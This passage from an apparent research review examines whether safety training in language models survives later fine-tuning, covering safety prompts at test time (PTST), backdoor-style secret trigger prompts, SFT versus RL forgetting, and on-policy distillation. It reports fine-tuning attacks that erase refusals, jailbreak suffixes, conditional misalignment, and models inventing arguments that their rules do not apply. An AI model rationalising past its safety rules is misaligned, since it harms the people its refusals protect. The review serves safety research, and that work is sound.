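Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, come closest. They trained gpt-oss-20b on a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer certain cheeses. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so including them made the effect of training easy to see. The training combined context distillation, RL and documents about the rules. They then used RL to reward the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems and penalize it for answering the same requests in plain form. They tested it on rewritten StrongREJECT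 requests that were not in the training data, and used a judge model to count the seriously harmful answers.

The original gpt-oss-20b went from 8% harmful answers to 82% in 60 training steps. The models trained on the constitution reached only 60% in the same number of steps, but after 120 steps they gave nearly as many harmful answers as the original. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on some of the other requests slowed the rise further, and their rate was 65% after 120 steps. Harmful answers rose about as slowly in a version trained on the constitution without the rule against harm, so the rule itself apparently did not cause the slowdown.

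The constitution did change how the models failed. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One such argument was that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". As in Yong and Bach's experiments, the models retained the rules but produced reasons not to follow them.

This is harsher than anything an insurance company would do, because it directly rewarded breaking a rule. The results for the two preferences are more relevant to ordinary training. The preference for America often faded even when the later RL did not reward the opposite, while the preference for cheeses mostly survived. A distilled policy may therefore weaken unevenly, and testing one rule would not show whether the others still hold.

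Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a charter for assigning ships to trade routes. The charter sometimes required a more expensive ship than profit alone would justify. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the main model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favor profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

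A fictional shipping task is very different from refusing harmful requests, and learning from documents is different from context distillation. But real customer data could easily contain such a minority of conflicting examples. A garage's chat logs might include a few conversations in which a mechanic explains how to start a car without its key. Asking the model about its policy would not reveal the damage, so a customer has to test how the model behaves.

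The general results probably also apply to plain context distillation, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning. Later training changes the same weights whether the refusals came from human-written examples or from a prompted teacher. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher with a safety constitution in its prompt gave overly short and conservative answers, and that distillation narrowed the student's answers further. Under the rebound theory, such a student should lose its policy sooner if narrow safety data strengthens the rebound, but confirming this would require an experiment that includes later fine-tuning.

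How well deliberative alignment survives fine-tuning is harder to predict. Because the model reasons about the policy first, its safety should depend less on the first few words of the answer. But later training can also damage that reasoning, as the self-jailbreaking models show. Those models had learned to reason about math and code rather than about a safety policy, and training on 50 examples of safety reasoning repaired one of them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI used its deliberative alignment methods on gpt-oss, so the original model in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment had probably been trained this way. That model lost its safety behavior within 60 steps, but the fine-tuning rewarded it for doing so. When safety is trained in may also matter, since *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that safety learned during pretraining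 survives later fine-tuning better than safety added after pretraining.

A written policy also contains distinctions that HEx-PHI and StrongREJECT don't measure, such as the car-theft rule's line between an overview and instructions. A fine-tuned model could stop making that distinction but still refuse the worst requests, and its attack success rate on these benchmarks would not change.

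## Whether a safety prompt restores what fine-tuning removed

A safety prompt can restore much of the safety that a model loses in fine-tuning, as long as the model was fine-tuned without that prompt. If the customer's training examples included the same prompt, the prompt is much less effective and can even leave the model less safe than having no prompt. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for both claims and proposes PTST, the recipe of fine-tuning without a safety prompt and deploying with one.

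Earlier experiments could not separate these cases. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing, so that any change in safety had to come from the training. Developers' official fine-tuning code usually keeps the format constant too, because a mismatch can hurt performance on the customer's task. Lyu and colleagues deliberately used different formats in training and testing.

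### Five formats in training, five in testing

The main experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat, which suits the question well because Meta trained some of the model's safety behavior into it through context distillation, although from short prompts and not from a full policy.

A template is the fixed text that surrounds each user message. The researchers used five templates, two in plain text and three with the special markers that show where a user's turn begins and ends in Llama 2-Chat. One of these three added nothing else, one added the Alpaca dataset's header, a neutral instruction to complete the request, and one added Meta's own safety prompt, a paragraph of instructions to answer helpfully without harmful, unethical or illegal content. They fine-tuned the model on grade-school math three times under each template and tested every resulting model under all five.

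GPT-4 scored the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so the rates below leave out answers that were harmful but scored lower. On AdvBench, a common set of 520 direct requests, the fine-tuned models often looked almost perfectly safe. The researchers therefore built DirectHarm4, which has 100 direct requests on each of four subjects where fine-tuned models tended to fail: malware, illegal drugs, phishing and disinformation. Choosing these subjects makes the rates higher than they would be on a broader test, but it doesn't favor one template over another.

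These are the results for the bare chat template with and without the safety prompt:

| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt at test | ASR on DirectHarm4 | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | No | 2.75% | 20.32% |
| Not fine-tuned | Yes | 0.00% | 6.52% |
| No | No | 11.00% | 33.39% |
| No | Yes | 1.08% | 30.00% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.08% | 33.51% |
| Yes | No | 6.83% | 31.59% |

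With no safety prompt in training or testing, math training made the model four times as likely to give a seriously harmful answer. Adding the prompt only at test time brought the rate down to about 4 in 400 requests. When the prompt was used in both training and testing, the model gave seriously harmful answers to about 72 in 400.

The last row is the most surprising. After the model was fine-tuned on math with the safety prompt, removing the prompt lowered the ASR from 18.08% to 6.83%, even though the same prompt had stopped every harmful answer before fine-tuning.

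Fine-tuning can greatly weaken a safety prompt's effect even if the operator sends the same text with every request. This matters for any company that fine-tunes on its own chat logs. If its assistant runs with a safety prompt, every logged conversation includes that prompt, and it stays in the training data unless the company removes it. Under PTST, the company would remove the safety text from the training examples and put it back at deployment.

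Switching to a different safety prompt after fine-tuning helps only partly. Self-Reminder, which places a safety instruction both before and after the user's message, held the attack success rate to 0.17% on the model fine-tuned without a prompt, but the rate was 6.92% on the model fine-tuned with Meta's prompt. A worked example of a refusal did better on the model fine-tuned with Meta's prompt, with a rate of 1.58%.

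Math accuracy was 3.5 points lower with PTST, which adds the safety prompt only at test time, than with the prompt at both stages. That loss is modest, but its size depends on the training template. A model trained under the Alpaca header scored 33.08% with the same header at test and 21.76% when the safety prompt replaced it, hardly better than the bare template before any training. Stopping training early did not match PTST, because accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) generally rose together when the template was the same at both stages. Under PTST, the ASR stayed low throughout training.

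### Other models and other training data

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B Instruct fine-tuned on math, and with Llama 2 fine-tuned on OpenOrca, a large collection of questions answered with written-out reasoning. Each cell below gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, first without the safety prompt at test time and then with it.

| Model and training data | Not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned without the prompt | Fine-tuned with the prompt |
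|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, OpenOrca | 2.75% → 0.75% | 36.25% → 2.50% | 18.50% → 21.50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, math | 27.25% → 0.75% | 22.75% → 4.50% | 36.25% → 27.00% |
| Mistral 7B, math | 50.00% → 4.50% | 77.25% → 19.00% | 74.00% → 48.00% |

In all three cases, the prompt was far more effective on the model fine-tuned without it. For these models, the failure rate with the prompt at test time was 7% of the rate without it on OpenOrca, 20% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25% for Mistral. For models fine-tuned with the prompt, the corresponding figures were 116%, 74% and 65%. OpenOrca is the best case for PTST because accuracy on an easy science test was also higher with the prompt only at test time (66.04%) than at both stages (52.95%).

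GPT-3.5 Turbo is unusual because math training without the safety prompt didn't make the unprompted model less safe, so the weights had lost no safety for a prompt to restore. The training did weaken the prompt's effect, even though the prompt was not in the training data. It multiplied the odds of a harmful answer under the safety prompt by about 6, compared with about 49 for training with the prompt. PTST therefore reduces the loss of the prompt's effect but doesn't prevent it.

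PTST fell even further short of restoring Mistral's original safety. Nearly one request in five still got a seriously harmful answer with PTST, compared with one in 22 before fine-tuning.

The effect was much smaller on ChatDoctor, a set of real conversations between patients and doctors. Fine-tuned Llama 2 models had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.05% with no safety prompt, 3.75% with the prompt during both fine-tuning and testing, and 1.50% with the prompt only during testing. The order is the same, but the ASR was low even without a safety prompt, so a company with similar data would have had little safety to restore.

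### Requests unlike the safety examples

A simpler remedy is to mix refusals into the customer's data. When Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers to the math training data, the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 fell to 2.50%, even with the safety prompt used in both training and testing. With no prompt at either stage, it fell to 0.25%, which left almost nothing for PTST to improve.

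But those safety examples were short, direct requests, much like the ones in the test. The researchers therefore wrote 100 requests that open like a math word problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving. The original model complied with 4% of these requests without the safety prompt and with none when the prompt was added.

| Safety prompt in fine-tuning | Safety prompt at test | ASR, math data only | ASR, with safety examples added |
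|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22% | 14% |
| Yes | Yes | 38% | 12% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 4% |

Here PTST did better without safety examples than either of the other arrangements did with them. That is a good argument for using the prompt as a backup, because a developer can't anticipate every form a harmful request will take. But the test is narrow, since all 100 requests ask for the same kind of post, and the results come from single training runs.

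The prompt was less effective against jailbreaks. The test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, each with a suffix (a string of tokens optimized to make Llama 2-Chat comply). The original model had an ASR of 4% without the safety prompt and 2% with it. After math training without the prompt, the ASR was 36.67% when the prompt was also absent in testing and 15.00% when it was added. Whenever training and testing used the same template, the ASR exceeded 20%.

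With PTST, 41% of the suffix attacks that had succeeded against the fine-tuned weights alone still succeeded, compared with 10% of direct requests. The suffixes were easier to resist than an adaptive attack would be, because their makers had optimized them against the original model rather than the fine-tuned one. The near-zero success rates on the original model suggest that many no longer worked well even there.

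### Why the training prompt matters

Lyu and colleagues concede that "our understanding of PTST remains quite limited". They suggest that models can combine a skill learned in one format with a rule stated in another, but don't explain how. Later work offers some possible explanations.

A model may partly tie what it learns to the prompt it was trained under. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a strong version of this in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned versions of the model on ordinary chat mixed with code that had hidden security flaws. Training on such code is known to make models malicious on unrelated subjects. With no system prompt, the models gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt requested answers in a code format, a model with 20% flawed code in its training mix gave such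 answers 22.3% of the time.

The instruction in such a cue may matter less than its form. In another of their experiments, GPT-4.1 learned an unwanted persona under a prompt about adopting unexpected characters. A prompt that forbade unexpected characters could also bring out the persona, though the rates varied widely between training runs. By analogy, a model that has learned eager compliance under a safety prompt might treat that prompt as a signal to comply, regardless of its instructions.

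This would explain why deleting the safety prompt made Llama 2 safer. Similarly, a model trained with the Alpaca header had an ASR of 46.42% when tested with it and 8.08% when tested with the bare template. But a mismatch between training and test templates isn't protective by itself, because the damage can carry over. The model trained with the bare template had a higher ASR with the Alpaca header (20.50%) than without it (11.00%).

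A second possible explanation is that the prompt affects how much training has to change the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt told the model to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English without that prompt, but often still used capitals. They think the prompt already accounted for the Spanish, so there was little pressure during training to change the model's general habits.

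A separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) puts the idea into symbols. Let T(M, C) be the strength of a trait in model M under prompt C. If training continues until the trait reaches a level T* set by the training data, whatever the prompt, then the change needed under the training prompt C_s is

T* − T(M, C_s)

Fine-tuning has much less to change in a model when the prompt already brings out the trait being trained than when the prompt suppresses it. In the second case, training makes the change with the suppressing prompt present.

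The math scores in Lyu and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Before fine-tuning, the safety prompt cut Llama 2's accuracy from 20.32% to 6.52%. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 33% with or without the prompt, a gain of about 27 points with it and 13 without it. The gain was also larger with the prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and the OpenOrca run. If part of that gain came from unlearning caution, the prompt would become less effective. This is an inference from accuracy scores, and nobody measured caution directly.

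A third, simpler explanation is that the model learns to ignore the safety prompt because no math problem requires it. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that instruction tuning with chat templates made several open models worse at using information in their context. Examples whose answers depend on the context are rare in common tuning datasets. Conversely, *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on realistic data built for the purpose considerably improved models' adherence to system prompts. Fine-tuning with a prompt can therefore strengthen the prompt's effect if the responses in the examples depend on it.

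Lyu and colleagues' safety examples are consistent with this, since they sharply cut the attack success rate when the safety prompt was present in training. But they helped just as much when it was absent, so they can't show that the model had learned to follow the prompt again. The three explanations are compatible, and under each of them it makes sense to keep the safety prompt out of training examples in which it plays no part.

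### Tests on newer models

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) still includes PTST among current defenses. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related idea on newer models. They varied the format of the training examples but did not add a safety prompt, so their results apply to only half of the PTST method.

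They trained small chat models on about 15,000 harmless instructions, using both the reference answers and the token probabilities of a larger model from the same family. One copy of each model saw the instructions in its usual chat format and another saw them as plain text. All copies then faced harmful requests in the chat format, as they would in deployment. These are the HarmBench results, scored by that benchmark's own classifier:

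| Model | Before training | Trained on plain text | Trained in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the gap for Gemma was much wider. The figure rose from 16.0% to 19.2% after plain-text training and to 51.4% after chat-format training.

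The researchers also looked for the difference inside the models. At each layer they took the average activations for harmful requests, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and scaled the result to length 1:

r = (mean h_harmful − mean h_harmless) / |mean h_harmful − mean h_harmless|

This "refusal direction" points from harmless toward harmful requests. It barely changed after plain-text training, with a cosine similarity to the original direction of 0.97 to 0.99. After chat-format training, the similarity was 0.53 to 0.75, and harmful and harmless requests lay closer together along the direction. The larger shift is not surprising, since the measurements also used the chat format.

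Plain-text training also taught the models less. Measured by overlap with reference answers, Llama improved about half as much as it did with chat-format training, and Gemma and Qwen improved less than a quarter as much. Some of the preserved safety may therefore reflect weaker training. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because one Llama model was both less useful and less safe than another, but those two models also differed in training method.

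The results support a practical version of the mismatch idea, but changing the format at test time protected the models only when the training had used the less familiar format. The chat-trained Gemma model's SORRY-Bench rate rose to 71.5% on plain text. An operator therefore can't make a damaged model safe by presenting requests in just any new format.

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* that retraining a maliciously fine-tuned model to be safe under one template often left it unsafe under another. They warn that a new system prompt can undo an apparently successful repair. A developer who uses PTST should therefore test the model with the exact deployment prompt and with any prompt an operator might substitute.

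### Tying refusals to a secret prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, added a special prompt to the fine-tuning data, but only in examples where the model refuses. They borrowed the idea from backdoor attacks, in which a few poisoned examples teach a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. In their method, the special prompt is the trigger, and it makes the model behave safely.

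The defense is for a company that fine-tunes models on customers' uploaded data and then hosts them:

1. Generate a secret prompt of 150 random tokens.
2. Write a few harmful requests with safe answers, and put the secret prompt before the system prompt in each.
3. Mix them into the customer's data, leaving the customer's own examples unchanged.
4. Fine-tune, then add the secret prompt to every request in deployment.

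With s for the secret prompt, p for the ordinary system prompt, u for the user's message and a for the answer, the training loss is

L(θ) = − Σ_customer log p_θ(a | p, u) − Σ_safety log p_θ(a | s, p, u)

Apart from their subject matter, the only consistent difference between the two sums is the presence of s. Harmful examples uploaded by a customer may increase this contrast, because they show the model complying when s is absent.

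The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm. They counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so their success rates aren't comparable with Lyu and colleagues'.

| Safety examples in fine-tuning | Secret prompt at test | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 94.91% |
| 11, without the secret prompt | No | 34.91% |
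| 11, without the secret prompt | Yes | 33.09% |
| 11, with the secret prompt | No | 26.18% |
| 11, with the secret prompt | Yes | 3.64% |

The original model had scored 3.27%, so the method almost completely undid a deliberate attack. Adding the random tokens only at test time had almost no effect, because random tokens have no meaning for a model until it has been trained with them.

The method was less effective on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it cut the ASR from 75.64% to 14.91%, while ordinary safety examples cut it only to 60.00%. When the researchers hid the harmful examples among 1,000 ordinary examples of summarizing conversations, the ASR on Llama 2 was 72.00% with no defense, 22.55% with ordinary safety examples and 10.55% with the secret prompt. Scores on general knowledge and task benchmarks barely changed. But all the examples that carried the secret prompt were refusals, so the model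 may also have begun refusing harmless questions that sound alarming, which those benchmarks don't measure.

Wang and colleagues also tested Llama 2's default safety prompt as the trigger, and the ASR was 7.64%. Essentially the same prompt lost its effectiveness in Lyu and colleagues' PTST experiments after appearing beside math problems in training. In Wang and colleagues' test it appeared only beside refusals, and it worked even though the rest of the training data was far more harmful. The examples paired with the prompt in training seem to matter more than whether the prompt appears there at all.

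### What the recipe leaves open

The models in the direct tests of PTST date from 2023. Developers have since trained models much more thoroughly to obey system prompts, and this stronger tendency might survive fine-tuning better. It might also give the safety prompt a larger initial effect, which fine-tuning could then reduce by more. None of the models Lyu and colleagues tested reasoned at length before answering, so their results don't show whether a reasoning model would keep consulting the safety prompt after a customer fine-tunes it.

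The prompts were also short and general. A request to avoid illegal content may be enough to bring back refusals of phishing emails, but the car-theft rule requires a finer distinction between giving an overview and giving instructions. With the policy restored, a locksmith's fine-tuned model might refuse to give either or might give both. Lyu and colleagues measured usefulness by performance on the customer's task and did not test over-refusal, which safety prompts tend to increase.

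PTST also depends on the deployer wanting the model to be safe, since a customer who controls both the training data and the final prompt can leave the safety prompt out. A hosting provider can enforce PTST by removing safety text from uploaded training examples and having its platform add a safety prompt.

A provider can put the safeguard outside the fine-tuned model instead of relying on the model to follow instructions. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a small classifier, generated for each fine-tuned model from the changes in its activations, that triggers a refusal for harmful requests and lets the model answer the rest. On fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B, it cut the rate of harmful answers from 19–31% to below 1%, while average task accuracy stayed within one percent. The system doesn't use a safety prompt that further fine-tuning could weaken, but the provider must generate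 a new classifier for each model, and the person running the model can still switch it off.

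## Whether the training method decides how long safety lasts

A developer who expects customers to fine-tune a model might try to train the safety policy in more firmly from the start. A common claim is that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) leaves safety fragile, while reinforcement learning (RL) makes it last. People often confuse this with two other claims, that RL makes a model safer to begin with and that a customer who later trains the model with RL does less damage than one who uses SFT. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the other two.

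A direct test would train a policy into one copy of a model with SFT and into another with RL, until both refuse the same share of harmful requests and the same share of harmless ones. It would then fine-tune each copy on a customer's task, once with SFT and once with RL. The attack success rates (ASRs) might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Developer trained the policy with | ASR after the customer's SFT | ASR after the customer's RL |
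|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40% | 8% |
| RL | 38% | 7% |

Here, how long safety lasts depends heavily on the customer's training method and hardly at all on the developer's. A study that compared only customers' methods would find a large advantage for RL, but that wouldn't give the developer a reason to switch to RL.

### Which method makes a model safer to begin with

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) compared SFT and RL on small reasoning models in *Beyond SFT*. For SFT, they used STAR-1, a set of safety requests with reasoning and answers written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. For RL, they used the same requests, but each model wrote its own answers and a separate reward model scored them.

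Two benchmarks measure safety. On AttaQ, a reward model rates answers to adversarial questions from 0 to 1. On AIR-Bench, GPT-4o judges how often the model refuses requests across 314 risk categories. The last column is accuracy on a mathematics competition.

| Model | Safety training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion weights | None added | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% |
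| | SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% |
| | RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | None added | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| | SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% |
| | RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% |

RL scored higher each time, by 2 or 3 points on AttaQ and 7 on AIR-Bench. The choice of SFT data made a much bigger difference. When Jia and colleagues used another dataset, SafeChain, for SFT, the training made Qwen3 less safe, lowering its AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49. STAR-1 also raised the score of a Granite model with a different architecture by only 0.02. The researchers suggest that answers written by DeepSeek-R1 suit models derived from it.

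The comparison between methods is weaker because the SFT models learned from another model's answers, while the RL models learned from their own, with a different source of judgment. AIR-Bench also rewards refusing, and the study did not test for over-refusal. It measured only initial safety, without later fine-tuning or targeted attacks. Even after RL, Qwen3 failed to refuse about 42% of the AIR-Bench requests. Pathmanathan and Huang likewise found that their student models still showed unsafe behavior from the original weights after an RL stage.

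RL had a much larger advantage in a study of complicated policies unrelated to refusals. In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to follow policies that weren't in its prompt. One policy was a six-level decision tree about pictures of colored shapes. Another gave rules for choosing among 13 software tools.

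They trained the model in three stages. It first practiced predicting the policy text, then learned from worked examples by SFT, and finally practiced by RL on questions with checkable answers. During RL, they sampled some answers with the policy in the prompt and treated them as if the model had written them without it. This gave the model good answers to learn from when its attempts without the policy nearly always failed.

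| Training | Decision tree | Choice of tool |
|---|---|---|
| None, policy in the prompt | 13.15% | 23.58% |
| SFT | 17.80% | 57.55% |
| SFT, then RL | 47.05% | 76.42% |
| Policy text, then SFT | 22.75% | 69.81% |
| Policy text, SFT, then RL with some prompted answers | 65.85% | 85.85% |

Most of the improvement on the decision tree came from RL. But RL was an extra stage after SFT, so the table doesn't show what the same amount of additional SFT would have achieved. The decision tree also has one right answer for each picture, so correct answers are easy to reward, whereas the car-theft rule needs a judge to decide whether an overview has become too specific.

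The same experiments also tested keeping a policy in the prompt after training it into the model. When Wang and colleagues put the decision tree back in the prompt of the best model in the table, its accuracy fell from 65.85% to 35.15%, still well above the untrained model. The model had learned to answer without the text, so a long policy before the question may have been unfamiliar. When they supplied a changed version of the tree, the model followed it 48.70% of the time, so training in the old policy did not stop it from learning a new one from the prompt. These results also measure only initial learning, because the experiments did not include later training by a customer.

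### Why later RL does less damage

The best-known argument for RL comes from research on catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions or tool use. Among copies that learned the new task equally well, those trained with RL kept nearly all their performance on six general benchmarks, while those trained with SFT lost a good deal of it.

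They found that they could predict the loss from how far the model's answers had moved on the new task. Let p₀ be the model before the new training and p the model after it. The predictor is

K = average over new-task requests x of KL( p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x) )

A curve based on K explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a toy network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Other measures, such as how much the weights or internal activations had changed, did much worse in the toy task.

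RL tends to keep K small because the model learns from its own samples, so it moves toward good answers it already gives fairly often. SFT may train the model on examples it would hardly ever have written.

Suppose that an insurance company's model gives a correct answer in its own style 30% of the time, a correct answer in the company's style 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. If RL rewards every correct answer equally, the ideal result keeps the two correct styles in their original proportion, 75% to 25%. The KL divergence of the new model from the old is then

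0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.30) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.10) ≈ 0.92

If SFT uses only examples in the company's style, the ideal result is that style every time, and the divergence is ln(1 / 0.10) ≈ 2.30. Both models always answer correctly, but SFT has moved the model two and a half times as far. Shenfeld and colleagues prove under simplifying assumptions that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct model with the smallest such divergence. (The proof measures the divergence in the opposite direction from K. In the toy task, that version predicted forgetting almost as well.)

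In this account, how much a model forgets depends on how close the training answers are to its own, not on whether it is trained with RL or SFT. The toy network forgot even less with SFT than with RL when the SFT labels were chosen to keep it as close as possible to its original answers. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed the main finding but found the KL explanation incomplete. SFT on general-knowledge questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on them by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tests by 38.5. RL raised the score by 14.6 points without lowering the average on other tests. Across their experiments on smaller models, KL and forgetting had a correlation of only 0.52. In one case, SFT on a model's own initial answers produced about a third as much KL as SFT on another model's answers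 (3.0 against 9.2) but slightly more forgetting (14.0 points against 11.9).

Chen and colleagues instead credit on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current model. RL normally includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but removing it made little difference in most runs. SFT still caused heavy forgetting when it used answers collected once from the starting model, but collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting. This matters for ordinary context distillation because the developer usually collects the teacher's answers only once.

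All of this concerns what a customer's later training erodes, and gives no reason to think that safety installed with RL lasts longer. One could even argue the opposite, since a policy installed through a small change to the weights might be removable with another small change.

Even for fine-tuning by customers, some of the evidence bears on safety only indirectly. None of Shenfeld and colleagues' six benchmarks tests refusals, and Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets but reported the results only as part of an average with other tests. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) tested safety directly across several models and found that SFT made them significantly more harmful, while RL with verifiable rewards, such as automatic checks of math answers, produced no detectable change. This is good evidence that RL harms safety less than SFT does, although it may have caused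 damage that the tests didn't detect. The finding is of limited use to the insurance company, which has good letters to train on but no automatic way to check new ones.

### RL that rewards the wrong thing

Staying close to the original model protects only behavior that doesn't conflict with the reward. If training rewards answering harmful requests, the closest model that earns the reward is one that has stopped refusing but is otherwise unchanged. Khursheed and colleagues' RL experiment on gpt-oss-20b is an example. *Bait* (2026) reports that several studies have found harmful RL more destructive than harmful SFT, partly because RL can remove safety while preserving the model's skills.

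So a fine-tuning service can't assume that RL is safe in itself. It can inspect a customer's examples in SFT, but in RL the harm may lie in the scoring rule even when the prompts look ordinary. The service would need to check which responses the rule scores highly.

### Distillation on the student's own answers

On-policy data need not involve RL. A developer can distill a policy by letting the student write the answers and having the teacher correct them token by token. With C for the policy text, as before, the loss is

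L(θ) = average over requests x and student answers y of Σ KL( p_θ(· | x, y_<l) ‖ p₀(· | C, x, y_<l) )

The sum runs over positions l, and y_<l is what the student has generated so far. Only the teacher receives the policy. It also receives the request and y_<l, and it outputs probabilities for the next token.

The difference between ordinary and on-policy distillation matters most when the student's answer begins by complying with a harmful request. In the earlier example, the prompted teacher refused to explain car theft 95% of the time and the student only 40%. About 5% of the training answers therefore begin by complying under ordinary distillation, compared with about 60% at first under the on-policy version, which gives the student far more practice at recovering from a wrong start. This should help if ordinary safety training mostly affects the opening words, but only if the teacher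 itself recovers when given a half-written harmful answer.

Ye and colleagues compared the two kinds of distillation for system prompts. On safety classification, on-policy distillation scored 2.4 points higher than ordinary distillation on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.1 points higher on a Qwen model, but 0.2 points lower on a smaller Llama model. These differences are modest, and the task did not test refusal.

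*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested refusals in five reasoning models. Each student model learned from a teacher, which was a frozen copy of the student with an added instruction, either encouraging refusal for harmful requests or encouraging help for harmless ones. The comparison models learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from answers they had written earlier under a refusal instruction. Both methods used the same requests.

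Averaged over the five models, the on-policy method lowered the rate of harmful answers by 4.7 points and over-refusal by 2.9 points compared with SFT, and raised reasoning and coding scores by 3.0 points. But for the largest Qwen model, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.1% to 1.9%, and for a smaller one, refusals on one set of harmless requests rose from 7.6% to 20.8%.

The teacher's instruction also made a large difference. Fu and colleagues tried 30 candidate instructions and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer from the frozen model into a safe one. In further training runs with three of them, whose rates ranged from 9% to 78%, the more effective instruction always produced the safer student. The SFT models had learned from a different instruction, so some of the on-policy method's advantage may come from a better instruction. A developer can measure a draft policy's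 success rate in the same way before training on it.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto et al., 2026) used the same approach to make models ignore jailbreaks. The student received a harmful request disguised by a jailbreak, while the teacher received the plain request, which it would normally refuse. The researchers then trained a separate attacker against each resulting model. The on-policy models resisted about 99% of attacks that used requests held out from training. The size of their advantage over SFT is unclear, because the abstract gives 87% as the SFT models' defense rate, while the introduction gives it as the attacker's success rate. SFT also harmed other skills more, in one case lowering a math benchmark score by 28 points.

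All three studies tested the models right after safety training. Their results support on-policy distillation as a better way to train a policy into a model, with less damage to its other abilities, but they don't show whether a customer's fine-tuning would remove that policy more slowly.

### Safety that began in pretraining

*Can Native Safety Travel?* did measure durability. It started from SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages before pretraining. They turned moderately unsafe pages into safer text with added context, and the worst pages into educational articles or conversations in which an assistant refuses. The paper tested whether another model could acquire the resulting safety by distillation, without repeating the pretraining.

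The student was SmolLM2, a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining. The researchers trained several versions, then fine-tuned each one for a single pass on grade-school math. HarmBench's classifier scored the responses, and the ASRs below are averages over four sets of harmful requests. General accuracy is an average over four benchmarks, measured before the math training.

| Model | ASR before math | ASR after math | General accuracy |
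|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with ordinary safety training added | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |
| SmolLM2, distillation on SafeLM's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |

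Initial safety is a poor guide to how long safety lasts. Before the math training, the student that learned from SafeLM's own answers had about one-eighth the attack success rate of the model with ordinary safety training, but afterward its rate was slightly higher than that model's.

On-policy data wasn't enough either, because a student with an ordinary teacher lost its safety just as fast. The student's safety lasted well only when on-policy training was combined with a safety-pretrained teacher. This suggests that the teacher's training history matters even when its answers look equally safe.

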